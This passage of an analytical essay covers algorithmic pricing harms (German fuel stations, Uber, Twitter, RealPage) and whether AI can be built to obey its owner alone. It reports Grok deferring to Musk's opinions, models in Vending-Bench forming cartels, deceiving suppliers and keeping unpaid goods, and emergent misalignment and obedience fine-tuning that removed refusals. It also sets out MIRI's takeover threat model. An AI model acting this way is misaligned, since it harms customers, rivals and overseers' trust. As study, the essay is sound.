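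German stations must report their prices to a public authority, so the researchers had an excellent record of prices, but they had to infer which stations used the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an earlier summary of the same research, describes the method. The team looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude-oil prices and to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

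A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. The researchers therefore looked at how many of a brand's stations had adopted the software. If many had, head office was probably helping with the cost, which makes a station likelier to adopt for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent, which would be 1.2 cents on a margin of, for example, 8 cents a litre.

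Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing from the software. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and there they were almost 40 percent higher than where none had. (Assad and her co-authors' 2020 working paper gave lower figures, 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent where two rivals both adopted.) If the software had merely been better at forecasting demand, the isolated stations should have profited too, which suggests that it raised margins by weakening competition.

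The likely mechanism is speed. After adopting the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a rise. Suppose both ferries charge £6 and one drops to £5. The cheaper boat is full for a week if the other takes a week to respond, but if the other responds in five minutes, the cut attracts almost no one and both companies earn less. Each program then does best by leaving the fare alone, and the two don't have to communicate. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a mathematical model that faster pricing technology can raise prices without any of the traditional strategies of collusion, and that one firm's superior technology can be enough to raise prices at all of them.

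Germany's public price record also lets motorists find the cheapest pump. But Clark and Ershov point out that such disclosure gives the software its training data and access to all rivals' prices, so the record may also have helped keep prices up.

The evidence has gaps. Nobody observed the software itself or knows whether neighbouring stations used the same product, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any fuel brand or software firm. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) cites critics who think the case for collusion by algorithm is fragile, and research in which learning programs lowered a seller's revenue when its rivals followed simple rules. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies language models as price-setters, calls the evidence from real markets "now substantial", but notes that most research on such collusion concerns two firms running the same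 program. The German result is the best of this evidence, but it applies to a market where every price is public and fuel differs little between stations.

Competition had not brought these prices down, and the law offered little help. Most countries forbid competitors to agree on prices but allow each to set a high price on its own, as the station owners apparently did.

### Uber's drivers and their unpaid hours

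A formula can leave out a worker's loss, just as it can a customer's. When Uber started in Britain, it calculated fares from time and distance and kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. It introduced "dynamic" pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

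*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compared drivers' earnings before and after the change. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for such workers. 258 drivers used data-protection law to obtain their records from Uber, which covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

Adjusted for inflation, but before deducting fuel and insurance, drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures include time drivers spent waiting for a job. Excluding that time, pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with complete records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

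Uber has said that its average cut is stable, and the researchers also found that the mean is still 25 percent. Yet the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. These can both be true because Uber now takes a larger share of the more expensive trips. With one fare of £10 and another of £40, Uber keeps £12.50 at a flat 25 percent. If it takes 10 percent of the small fare and 40 percent of the large one, the average of the two rates is still 25 percent, but Uber keeps £17. Part of the 38 percent rise may have other causes, since the earlier period included the pandemic, and the paper mentions an inflation adjustment for its pay figures but not for this one.

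Drivers' waiting time matters most for judging what Uber's system optimizes. Uber pays drivers from the moment they accept a job until they drop the passenger off, so an extra idle driver costs the company almost nothing. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's finding that waiting counts as working time, but Binns and colleagues report that Uber has only partly complied.

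Those idle drivers do benefit passengers, whose cars arrive sooner. Peter Cohen and colleagues, some of them Uber employees, estimated in 2016 that for every dollar American passengers spent on Uber's basic service, they gained about $1.60 in value beyond what they paid. This is the gain shown in the ferry table's last column, measured for a real company, and it is large. Passengers may since have lost some of it, as the British study found higher fares after dynamic pricing. Uber also loses money on some trips because it pays the driver more than it charges the passenger.

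The 258 volunteers are a small share of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to join. Drivers also complained that Uber had recruited many more drivers, which would lengthen waits under any pricing formula. Binns and colleagues accept that their design cannot prove dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Their evidence on how Uber now divides each fare is stronger because it comes directly from Uber's own records.

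Drivers obtained those records only because the law entitled them to request them. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average cut for the week, though still not its cut for each trip. Colorado requires companies like Uber to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a job before they accept it.

### What users click and what they want

Social media companies charge most users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers, so their ranking software usually aims to increase engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent watching. In April 2023, Twitter's program ranked tweets by predicting ten such actions. Like a hamlet's grade in Vietnam, these actions are only a rough measure of what people want, since people also reply to posts that infuriate them.

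In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, using 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like them.

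The tweets selected by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than the latest tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call a medium-sized difference. They were also more hostile to political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the company was getting more of what it measured even though users said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the latest ones.

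The obvious remedy is to include users' answers in the objective function. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from the same twenty or so tweets, the ten that each user had rated highest. These tweets were happier and less angry than the ones Twitter's own ranking chose. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side and there was less hostility towards the reader's side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, so a feed that serves its reader better may do little for those opponents.

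The study covered Twitter at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It is also unclear whether the effects last. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied ranking on Facebook and Instagram over up to three months in 2020 and found no significant change in how users felt about political opponents.

An owner can also use ranking for more personal ends. In the same month as Milli's study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's tweets by 1,000 after a tweet by President Biden drew more views than his. Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, called reports of special treatment false.

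### RealPage and the renters

The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends a rent to landlords each day. It resembles the software at German petrol stations, except that petrol prices are public. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords gave the company confidential information about their lettings and that its software used this to set rents for their competitors. The government also alleged that the software had features to limit price decreases and align rivals' rents, and that competing managers exchanged sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. Prosecutors could therefore point to an exchange between competitors that a court could forbid, which they lacked in the German case.

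ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described RealPage's pricing software in October 2022, and tenants began suing within days. By mid-2023 there were more than twenty lawsuits. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used the software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in 2026. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and may train its models on such data only once it is twelve months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that aligned rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). North Carolina's own case continued. LivCor, one of the landlords, also settled without admitting liability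 (*LivCor Consent Judgment*, 2026).

In a separate action brought by renters, a court in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements in which 41 landlords and managers pay $359.9 million. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the market, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. Lawyers' fees and other approved costs take about $138 million of the fund, and a renter with a valid claim can count on a first payment of only $10. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the renters' official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right. Claims against RealPage and the remaining landlords continue, and Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, cites a legal expert who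 doubts that the approval will end the dispute.

RealPage insists that its data historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal (2025). This claim has some support. Landlords lose money on empty flats, and the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that those using such software cut rents faster than other landlords in bad times, though they also raised them faster in good times.

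Opinions differ on how much the federal settlement achieved. Fisher (2026), in *Closing Costs*, a critical review for the American Antitrust Institute, accepts its goals in theory. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on mostly as before. The firm has a point, because the terms restrict the data and some of the features but not the objective function. RealPage's software can still be set to maximize the landlord's revenue, and tenants must rely on competition between landlords to keep rents down.

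### Corporations as slow AI

In all these cases, people chose the objective and software pursued it. Some writers argue that the company itself already works like such a program. In the 1950s, Wiener counted corporations among the machines. The best-known recent version of the idea comes from the British novelist Charles Stross, who described corporations as old and very slow AIs in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017.

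Stross compared corporations with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Its makers tell it to produce paperclips, and it turns everything within reach into them. A corporation takes in information, acts on it through rules and procedures, and judges the result largely by one number. It outlives the people in it. A manager who gives up too much profit for the sake of decency may lose her job to someone less scrupulous, so the company can keep pursuing profit even if few of its staff care much about it. Stross thought a whole industry could behave like this. Carmakers, oil companies, road-builders and insurers together sustain a system in which well over a million people a year die on the roads, though none of them wants those deaths.

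In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman included states in the comparison. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man and likened it to a clockwork automaton. In Runciman's account, people built states and corporations to do what individuals cannot, such as keeping a promise for a hundred years. These artificial agents are made up of people but are not human, and they brought enormous gains in wealth and security along with wars and exploitation. Much therefore depends on what these older agents do with AI, and on whether states keep control of corporations that have it.

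The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in the *New Yorker* in May 2023 that we think of AI as a management-consulting firm like McKinsey. An executive who wants to dismiss staff can hire consultants to recommend it, and then say that he is following expert advice. An executive can use AI in the same way, and "the algorithm" is even harder to argue with. Chiang thought that even an AI that obeyed perfectly and kept checking that it had understood its instructions could do as much harm as McKinsey, because the harm comes from what the clients ask for. He also doubted that a more public-spirited AI would help, since companies would buy the one that did more for their shareholders.

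People often quote Stross and Chiang together, but the two worry about different things. Stross describes a misaligned corporation whose managers serve its aim even though they may dislike it, while Chiang sees the danger in the owners of an obedient machine. Only Chiang's version directly supports the claim about owner-directed AI. If Stross is right, the claim's first step is somewhat doubtful, because the people who pay for a system may have less freedom to choose its aims than they seem to.

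The ferry example shows that each can be right in different conditions. A company with the only boat can charge £4 and still make £21, so if it charges £6, its owner has chosen to. When several boats compete and profits are thin, an owner who is generous to passengers or crew may go out of business. Most of the companies in this section have room to choose. Uber decided to split fares in a new way, and landlords decided to share their data.

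Chiang's account is too simple in one respect, because employers also buy AI that helps their workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as they gained access to an AI assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. Customers were also more polite to them. But the employer chose the system because it raised output, and could have used the gain to pay workers more or to employ fewer of them.

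### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics of the slow-AI thesis reply that corporations are made of people. Employees bring their own aims and consciences to work, and even profit-seeking decisions are made by people who understand what a customer or a child is. This is true, but it protects outsiders only if someone inside notices the harm and has the standing to object. When software divides each fare, for example, there is no dispatcher to notice that a driver is waiting.

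A second reply, made in 2018 by Robert Miles, who makes films about AI safety, is that a corporation can do far more than one person but cannot have a better idea than the best idea any of its staff comes up with. One test of this is a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with the help of several young experts. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he won. Corporations have superhuman breadth, since nobody could build an airliner alone, but their staff think at human speed, and rivals and regulators can usually work out what they are doing. A machine that out-thinks every person would not be limited in this way, so centuries of living with corporations offer little reassurance about it.

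Governments can also regulate a corporation or end it. A criminal conviction put the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business in 2002, three years before the Supreme Court overturned the verdict. The East India Company was harder to control. It ruled much of India with an army larger than Britain's own, and Parliament did not take away its powers until 1858, after a huge rebellion and about a century after the company's first great conquests. To dissolve a corporation, a state must be stronger than it and willing to act. Even with RealPage, a far less powerful company, three and a half years passed between the first lawsuits and an approved federal settlement.

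The corporate analogy is still useful in a modest way. Corporations show that an organisation can injure people it has nothing against simply by pursuing a narrow aim well, and that making its tools more obedient doesn't help those people. Rivals, courts and journalists have changed companies' behaviour by making harm expensive or a method illegal, usually without changing the aim. The analogy doesn't establish that AI will escape control, or that its owners will be able to rule with it. Every large corporation so far has needed thousands of people to carry out its decisions, so corporate history is a poor guide to a company that could do without them.

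## Can an AI be built to obey its owner alone?

A company that hoped to replace its thousands of employees with machines would need those machines to follow its orders. The second step of the claim is that engineers can build a machine that follows only its owner's orders. Someone wrote the formula for the ferry's pricing program, and anyone who reads it can see whom the program serves. But armies and companies now also buy language models, whose conduct nobody writes out line by line.

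### How a language model's conduct is set

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic first trains a large network of adjustable numbers on trillions of words from books, websites and computer code. A program changes the numbers until the network predicts the next word well. The developer chooses the texts, but millions of other people wrote them. At this stage the network can continue almost any text in almost any voice, and it has no settled disposition to help anyone.

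The developer then trains the model towards a written description of good conduct, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Contractors write sample answers or choose the better of two, or another AI system grades answers against the description. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The developer's staff control this stage, although contractors and grading software interpret the staff's description.

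The company that deploys the model then places standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. A letting agency that uses a model to answer tenants' complaints, for example, might tell it to deal with repairs and not to discuss rent reductions. Tenants don't usually see these instructions. The agency can rewrite them in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes far longer and costs far more.

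The tenant's request comes last. The model receives it and the system prompt as one stretch of text, with markers showing who wrote each part. How much weight the model gives each part depends on its earlier training. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described such training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They gave a model many examples of conflicting instructions and rewarded it for following the higher-ranking one. The model then resisted attempts to override its instructions much better, including kinds that were not in the training.

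### Who outranks whom

Suppose the tenant's heating has failed and she asks whether she can claim a rent reduction. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules first, the deploying company's instructions second and the user's third, so the agency's ban overrides her request. Text the model finds on a web page or in a document has no authority unless one of these three gives it some.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 ranks the same three parties in the same order, but less strictly. The agency may limit what the model discusses, but may not use it against the tenant. The model should tell her it can't help with rent, so she can ask elsewhere, and it should refuse an order to tell her falsely that she has no such right. Anthropic also wants its models to refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously unethical.

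Both companies' written rules therefore exclude a machine that obeys its owner alone, but the companies wrote these rules and can change them. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models, and that it trains some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the constitution.

These rankings also cover only people who give the model instructions. LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly, to include people a system affects who never use it. A neighbour whose ceiling is dripping because of the tenant's boiler has no place in the ranking. The model can consider his interests only if the developer has trained it to care about harm to outsiders.

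LaCroix also argues that an AI system, unlike an employee, has only the values people program into it and none of its own that might conflict with its principal's. That would make it easier for an owner to get obedience from an AI than for an employer to get it from an employee. But training on text gives a model many dispositions that nobody at the company chose, and a well-known case from 2025 involved one of them.

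### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). When he asked which side Grok supported, it searched Musk's social network, X, for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

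Grok's system prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison thought Grok had more likely inferred the behaviour from the fact that Musk owned xAI than followed a secret order, as many people suspected. xAI gave a similar explanation in a statement on 15 July, which Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company".

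xAI had already added a line to the system prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports. It also promised a fix to the model itself. If xAI's account is right, the case doesn't show that an owner can order loyalty, because nobody had ordered it. It shows that a model can start deferring to its owner without being told to. The account comes from xAI, however, and no outsider has examined the training.

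Musk's deliberate changes are better evidence of what an owner can do. That same week, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite concerns. The New York Times, which reported this in September 2025, also asked versions of Grok from May and July 41 political questions. The answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third. Musk could change a particular answer overnight but had much less control over Grok's politics as a whole.

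### Whose politics do other models express?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, compares how favourably more than a dozen models described several thousand political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models from different parts of the world differed in how favourably they described the same people. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, in line with their makers' popular reputations. Chinese models divided into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

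The differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce them, but they could still be small. The researchers also inferred the makers' worldviews from their countries and reputations, without surveying executives or engineers. The same model gave different judgements in different languages. The text it learned from in each language is a likelier cause of this than its owner, who is the same whatever the language.

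An earlier study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), separates the effect of the text a model learns from and the effect of later training. Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues asked nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Models trained only on text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and one of them expressed approval of President Biden more than 99 percent of the time.

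So the second stage of training can change a model's opinions a great deal. But most of the raters were contractors whom OpenAI had hired to make the model more helpful, and the company probably didn't ask for a near-unanimous verdict on Biden. A model's makers clearly influence its opinions, but only some of that influence reflects what the owner wanted.

### Training a model to protect its principal

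*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, is the most direct test of whether engineers can train loyalty. Its starting point is that developers train models to be helpful and honest with everyone, which can hurt the person a model is working for. In one of the paper's simulated rent negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 told the other side the user's budget.

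They define loyalty as two abilities. A loyal agent keeps back private information that the other side could exploit, and it doesn't let the other side's manipulation change its decisions. To measure the first, they let a second language model, playing the opponent, read the agent's reply and guess the principal's secrets. Each secret has a weight from 1 to 3 for its importance, and leakage is the weighted share that the opponent recovers. The reward in training is:

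reward = progress on the task − 0.5 × leakage

Suppose a tenant's agent must hide her top budget (weight 3), moving date (2) and job (1). A reply that reveals only the budget has a leakage of 3/6, or 0.5. If that reply also makes full progress on the task, which scores 1, its reward is 0.75. A reply that reveals none of these facts but makes only two-thirds of the progress gets 0.67. The formula therefore discourages an agent from keeping secrets by saying nothing useful.

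For the second ability, the agent reads a file that contains planted material, such as an invented endorsement or a false deadline, and then chooses between options such as investments. Its choice is correct if it matches the one the genuine evidence supports.

The team built 10,298 such cases and trained three small, freely available models on most of them. The table gives percentages on cases held back for testing, with two much larger commercial models for comparison.

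| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 19.0 | 53.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 5.6 | 58.6 | 71.3 |
| Marin-8B | 56.6 | 13.0 | 51.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | – | 84.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3 | – | 87.9 | – |

All three models also made more progress on their tasks after training. Qwen and Llama kept more than 80 percent of the reduction in leakage when they faced an opponent they had not trained with. Prompting a model to be loyal was much less dependable. It halved Llama's leakage, made no difference to Marin's and slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's. Training Qwen in mathematics didn't make it more loyal, so this kind of loyalty seems to need its own training.

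The models didn't achieve this by lying more. The researchers checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 percent, about the same before and after training. But the cases were synthetic, and other AI systems did most of the scoring. Leakage was also measured one reply at a time, while a real landlord can keep asking for weeks.

Huang and colleagues also limit loyalty by assuming a legitimate principal, putting legal and safety duties first, and excluding cases in which the law requires disclosure. Within these limits, loyalty may most help people with little power, such as a tenant facing a professional negotiator. But the limits come mainly from the choice of cases. The reward formula has no term for the landlord's interests, just as the ferry's had none for the passengers'. Someone with worse intentions could choose other cases, though this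 experiment doesn't show how well the method would then work.

### Can a general model be given a single purpose?

An owner may need only a machine that pursues one aim, rather than one that is loyal in everything. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, has tried this with most of the leading models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its system prompt states that it will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

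Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Later models showed no steady trend in behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found only price-fixing in that model, and less of it. In the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered an agreement with a rival. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so.

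A few sentences in a system prompt were enough to make general models pursue a single number for a simulated year. They still showed the regard for others they had learned in earlier training, but inconsistently. No one had told the models to fix prices, which is a crime, and an owner couldn't have predicted from the instructions alone which laws a model would break.

The worst-behaved models did not always earn the most. Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and earned less, but much of the drop may have come from a setting that made it reason at great length, since its profits rose sharply when Andon Labs lowered that setting. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on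 Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three new models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and made $14,428, second to GPT-6 Astra's $15,515.

Some of this misconduct may result from the test being a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. Real businesses have been harder for AI systems to run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up companies and run them for actual profit. The companies shown have mostly made a few sales and lost small amounts. One that prints funeral programmes had sold two and lost $503.

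Further training could narrow a model more thoroughly than a prompt does, but it can also change behavior it wasn't meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples presented the flawed code as material for a security class. An owner who trains a model to cheat customers might therefore get one that also cheats the owner.

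### Obeying one person and refusing everyone else

It is easy to make a model obedient. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on only ten examples in which a model introduced itself as an "absolutely obedient agent". The models then carried out most of the harmful requests they had previously refused, and they did so for any user rather than only their owner.

The simplest way to make such a machine serve one person is to let nobody else use it. A chief executive could keep an obedient model on the company's own computers and hold the only password. This requires no new science and would be enough for private work such as planning a takeover or searching employees' messages.

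An AI that obeys its owner alone must deal with other people without taking orders from them. One that runs a company, for example, must read emails from customers, suppliers and rivals' software. *Loyal Agents* shows that training can help with this in short exchanges, but even the best of the trained models leaked some secrets and made the wrong decision in about a fifth of cases or more. That error rate may be tolerable in a rent negotiation, but a ruler who relied on such a system for his safety would want a far lower one.

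The owner also has to trust the people who maintain the machine. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt or retrain the model can change whom it obeys, perhaps without the owner noticing. An owner who can't do this work depends on a few engineers, unless the machine can maintain itself and distinguish the owner's wishes from the engineers'.

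Exclusive loyalty in that stronger sense remains conjecture. No published experiment has shown a leading model serving one person across many kinds of work for months, against the law and everyone else's interests, while skilled people tried to change its allegiance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the large developers say they don't want to build such a model, and an owner who did would have little reason to publish. Developers can already train a model to favour its principal in specified tasks, and the methods work on models small enough for a university to train.

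## Would the owner stay in control of the machine?

A model that can keep a tenant's budget secret is no threat to a government. An owner who wanted decisive power over other people would need a far more capable machine, and some researchers think nobody could control one. If they are right, the second step of the claim, that the owner stays in control, fails for the machines that would make the other steps frightening.

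### The case that nobody would own a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, made this case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes the book's central warning, which covers "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A superintelligence is an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including scientific, economic and military ones. MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the argument in steps.

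1. *AI will not stop at human ability.* Once computers can do a task at all, they usually overtake people soon afterwards. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to go from losing every match against the weakest professionals to winning every match against the strongest.
2. *A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.* Long projects in an unpredictable world need a system that keeps returning to its target whatever gets in the way, as a chess program does.
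3. *It will very likely pursue the wrong goals.* Present methods change how a model behaves in training, but engineers have no reliable way to give it a goal of their choosing or to check which goal it has.
4. *A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.* More resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal, and people are rivals who also use resources. A machine that thought ten thousand times faster than people could do about two hundred years of thinking in a week.

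MIRI concludes that it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Ordinarily, whoever develops a powerful technology has it and can use it against others, but with a superintelligence, "the ASI has you." MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

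The third premise weakens the claim about owners the most. MIRI separates two problems: choosing a goal that would be safe if a machine pursued it to the limit, and getting any chosen goal into the machine. The father in *The Monkey's Paw* had only the first problem, because the paw did act on his wish. MIRI considers the second more fundamental and thinks developers are nowhere near solving it, so a selfish owner is no closer to getting his wish than a kind one. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the same point about races between good and bad builders, arguing that an AI's preferences aren't "sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

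MIRI supports the third premise mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, but people ended up wanting sugar and fat, which were once good signs of nourishing food, and they still wanted them after inventing junk food. Training might likewise leave a machine with goals that match its makers' wishes only under the conditions of training. If the second premise is also true, the mistake would be hard to correct. A person who tries to stop a machine from pushing a ball up a hill is an obstacle to its goal, just as a wall is, and so is an owner who tries to change that goal.

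MIRI also does not expect the machine to find its owner useful enough to keep. People stopped feeding horses in exchange for work once they had cars, even though economists know that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one when it is better at everything. The owner and everyone he had hoped to rule would be in the same position as the horses.

### What the two camps agree on

People who fear the owners of intelligent machines and people who fear the machines themselves agree on a good deal. MIRI's Malo Bourgon said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence would, in principle, probably give its holder a decisive advantage over everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the default course of AI development to end in human extinction. Yet in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called for democratic ways of choosing the values of superintelligent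 systems, because a handful of these systems would effectively control the armies and what people see. Both men accept that such a machine would be dangerous in the hands of an owner who could control it, but they doubt that the owner could.

Critics have attacked several of the premises. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that the weakest is the assumption that a machine with superhuman intelligence would be powerful enough to kill everyone. If that criticism is right, it also weakens the claim about owners, since a machine that couldn't overpower humanity for itself couldn't do so for an owner either. But the criticism applies less to an owner who already has an army, a fortune or a high office, because he might need only a modest addition to his power, whereas a machine acting alone would start with nothing.

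Other critics doubt that a machine with the wrong goals would seek power. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2024 that a moderate amount of power often serves a goal as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to subdue humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that the drawbacks would be small for a machine far superior to people, and that some goals have no natural limit. More power always helps with a goal like "maximise pleasure", which is never finished, unlike "have fun tonight". They expect companies to build machines with open-ended goals because such machines are more useful. But they concede that a machine with limited goals, or one that runs on a bundle of habits, might be misaligned without trying to take over, which would leave its owner with a faulty tool.

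The objection is therefore much stronger against an owner whose plan depends on a machine that could defeat everyone else combined than against an owner who needs only substantial help from a machine.

### When better alignment arms the owner

MIRI may be too pessimistic, and engineers may learn to align very capable machines. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. They assume AGI could dominate humanity if it tried. They argue that anyone who believes a misaligned AGI might do this for its own ends should also believe that an aligned one might do it for whoever commands it.

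Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned AGI would cause a catastrophe 50 percent of the time, and an aligned one 10 percent of the time because its owner misuses it. If engineers have an even chance of aligning the machine, the total risk is 30 percent, with 25 points from misalignment and 5 from the owner. If better methods raise the chance of alignment to 90 percent, the risk from misalignment falls to 5 points and the risk from the owner rises to 9, for a total of 14 percent. Better alignment has more than halved the total risk, and most of what remains comes from the owner. If owners were as dangerous as misaligned machines, better alignment would not reduce the total.

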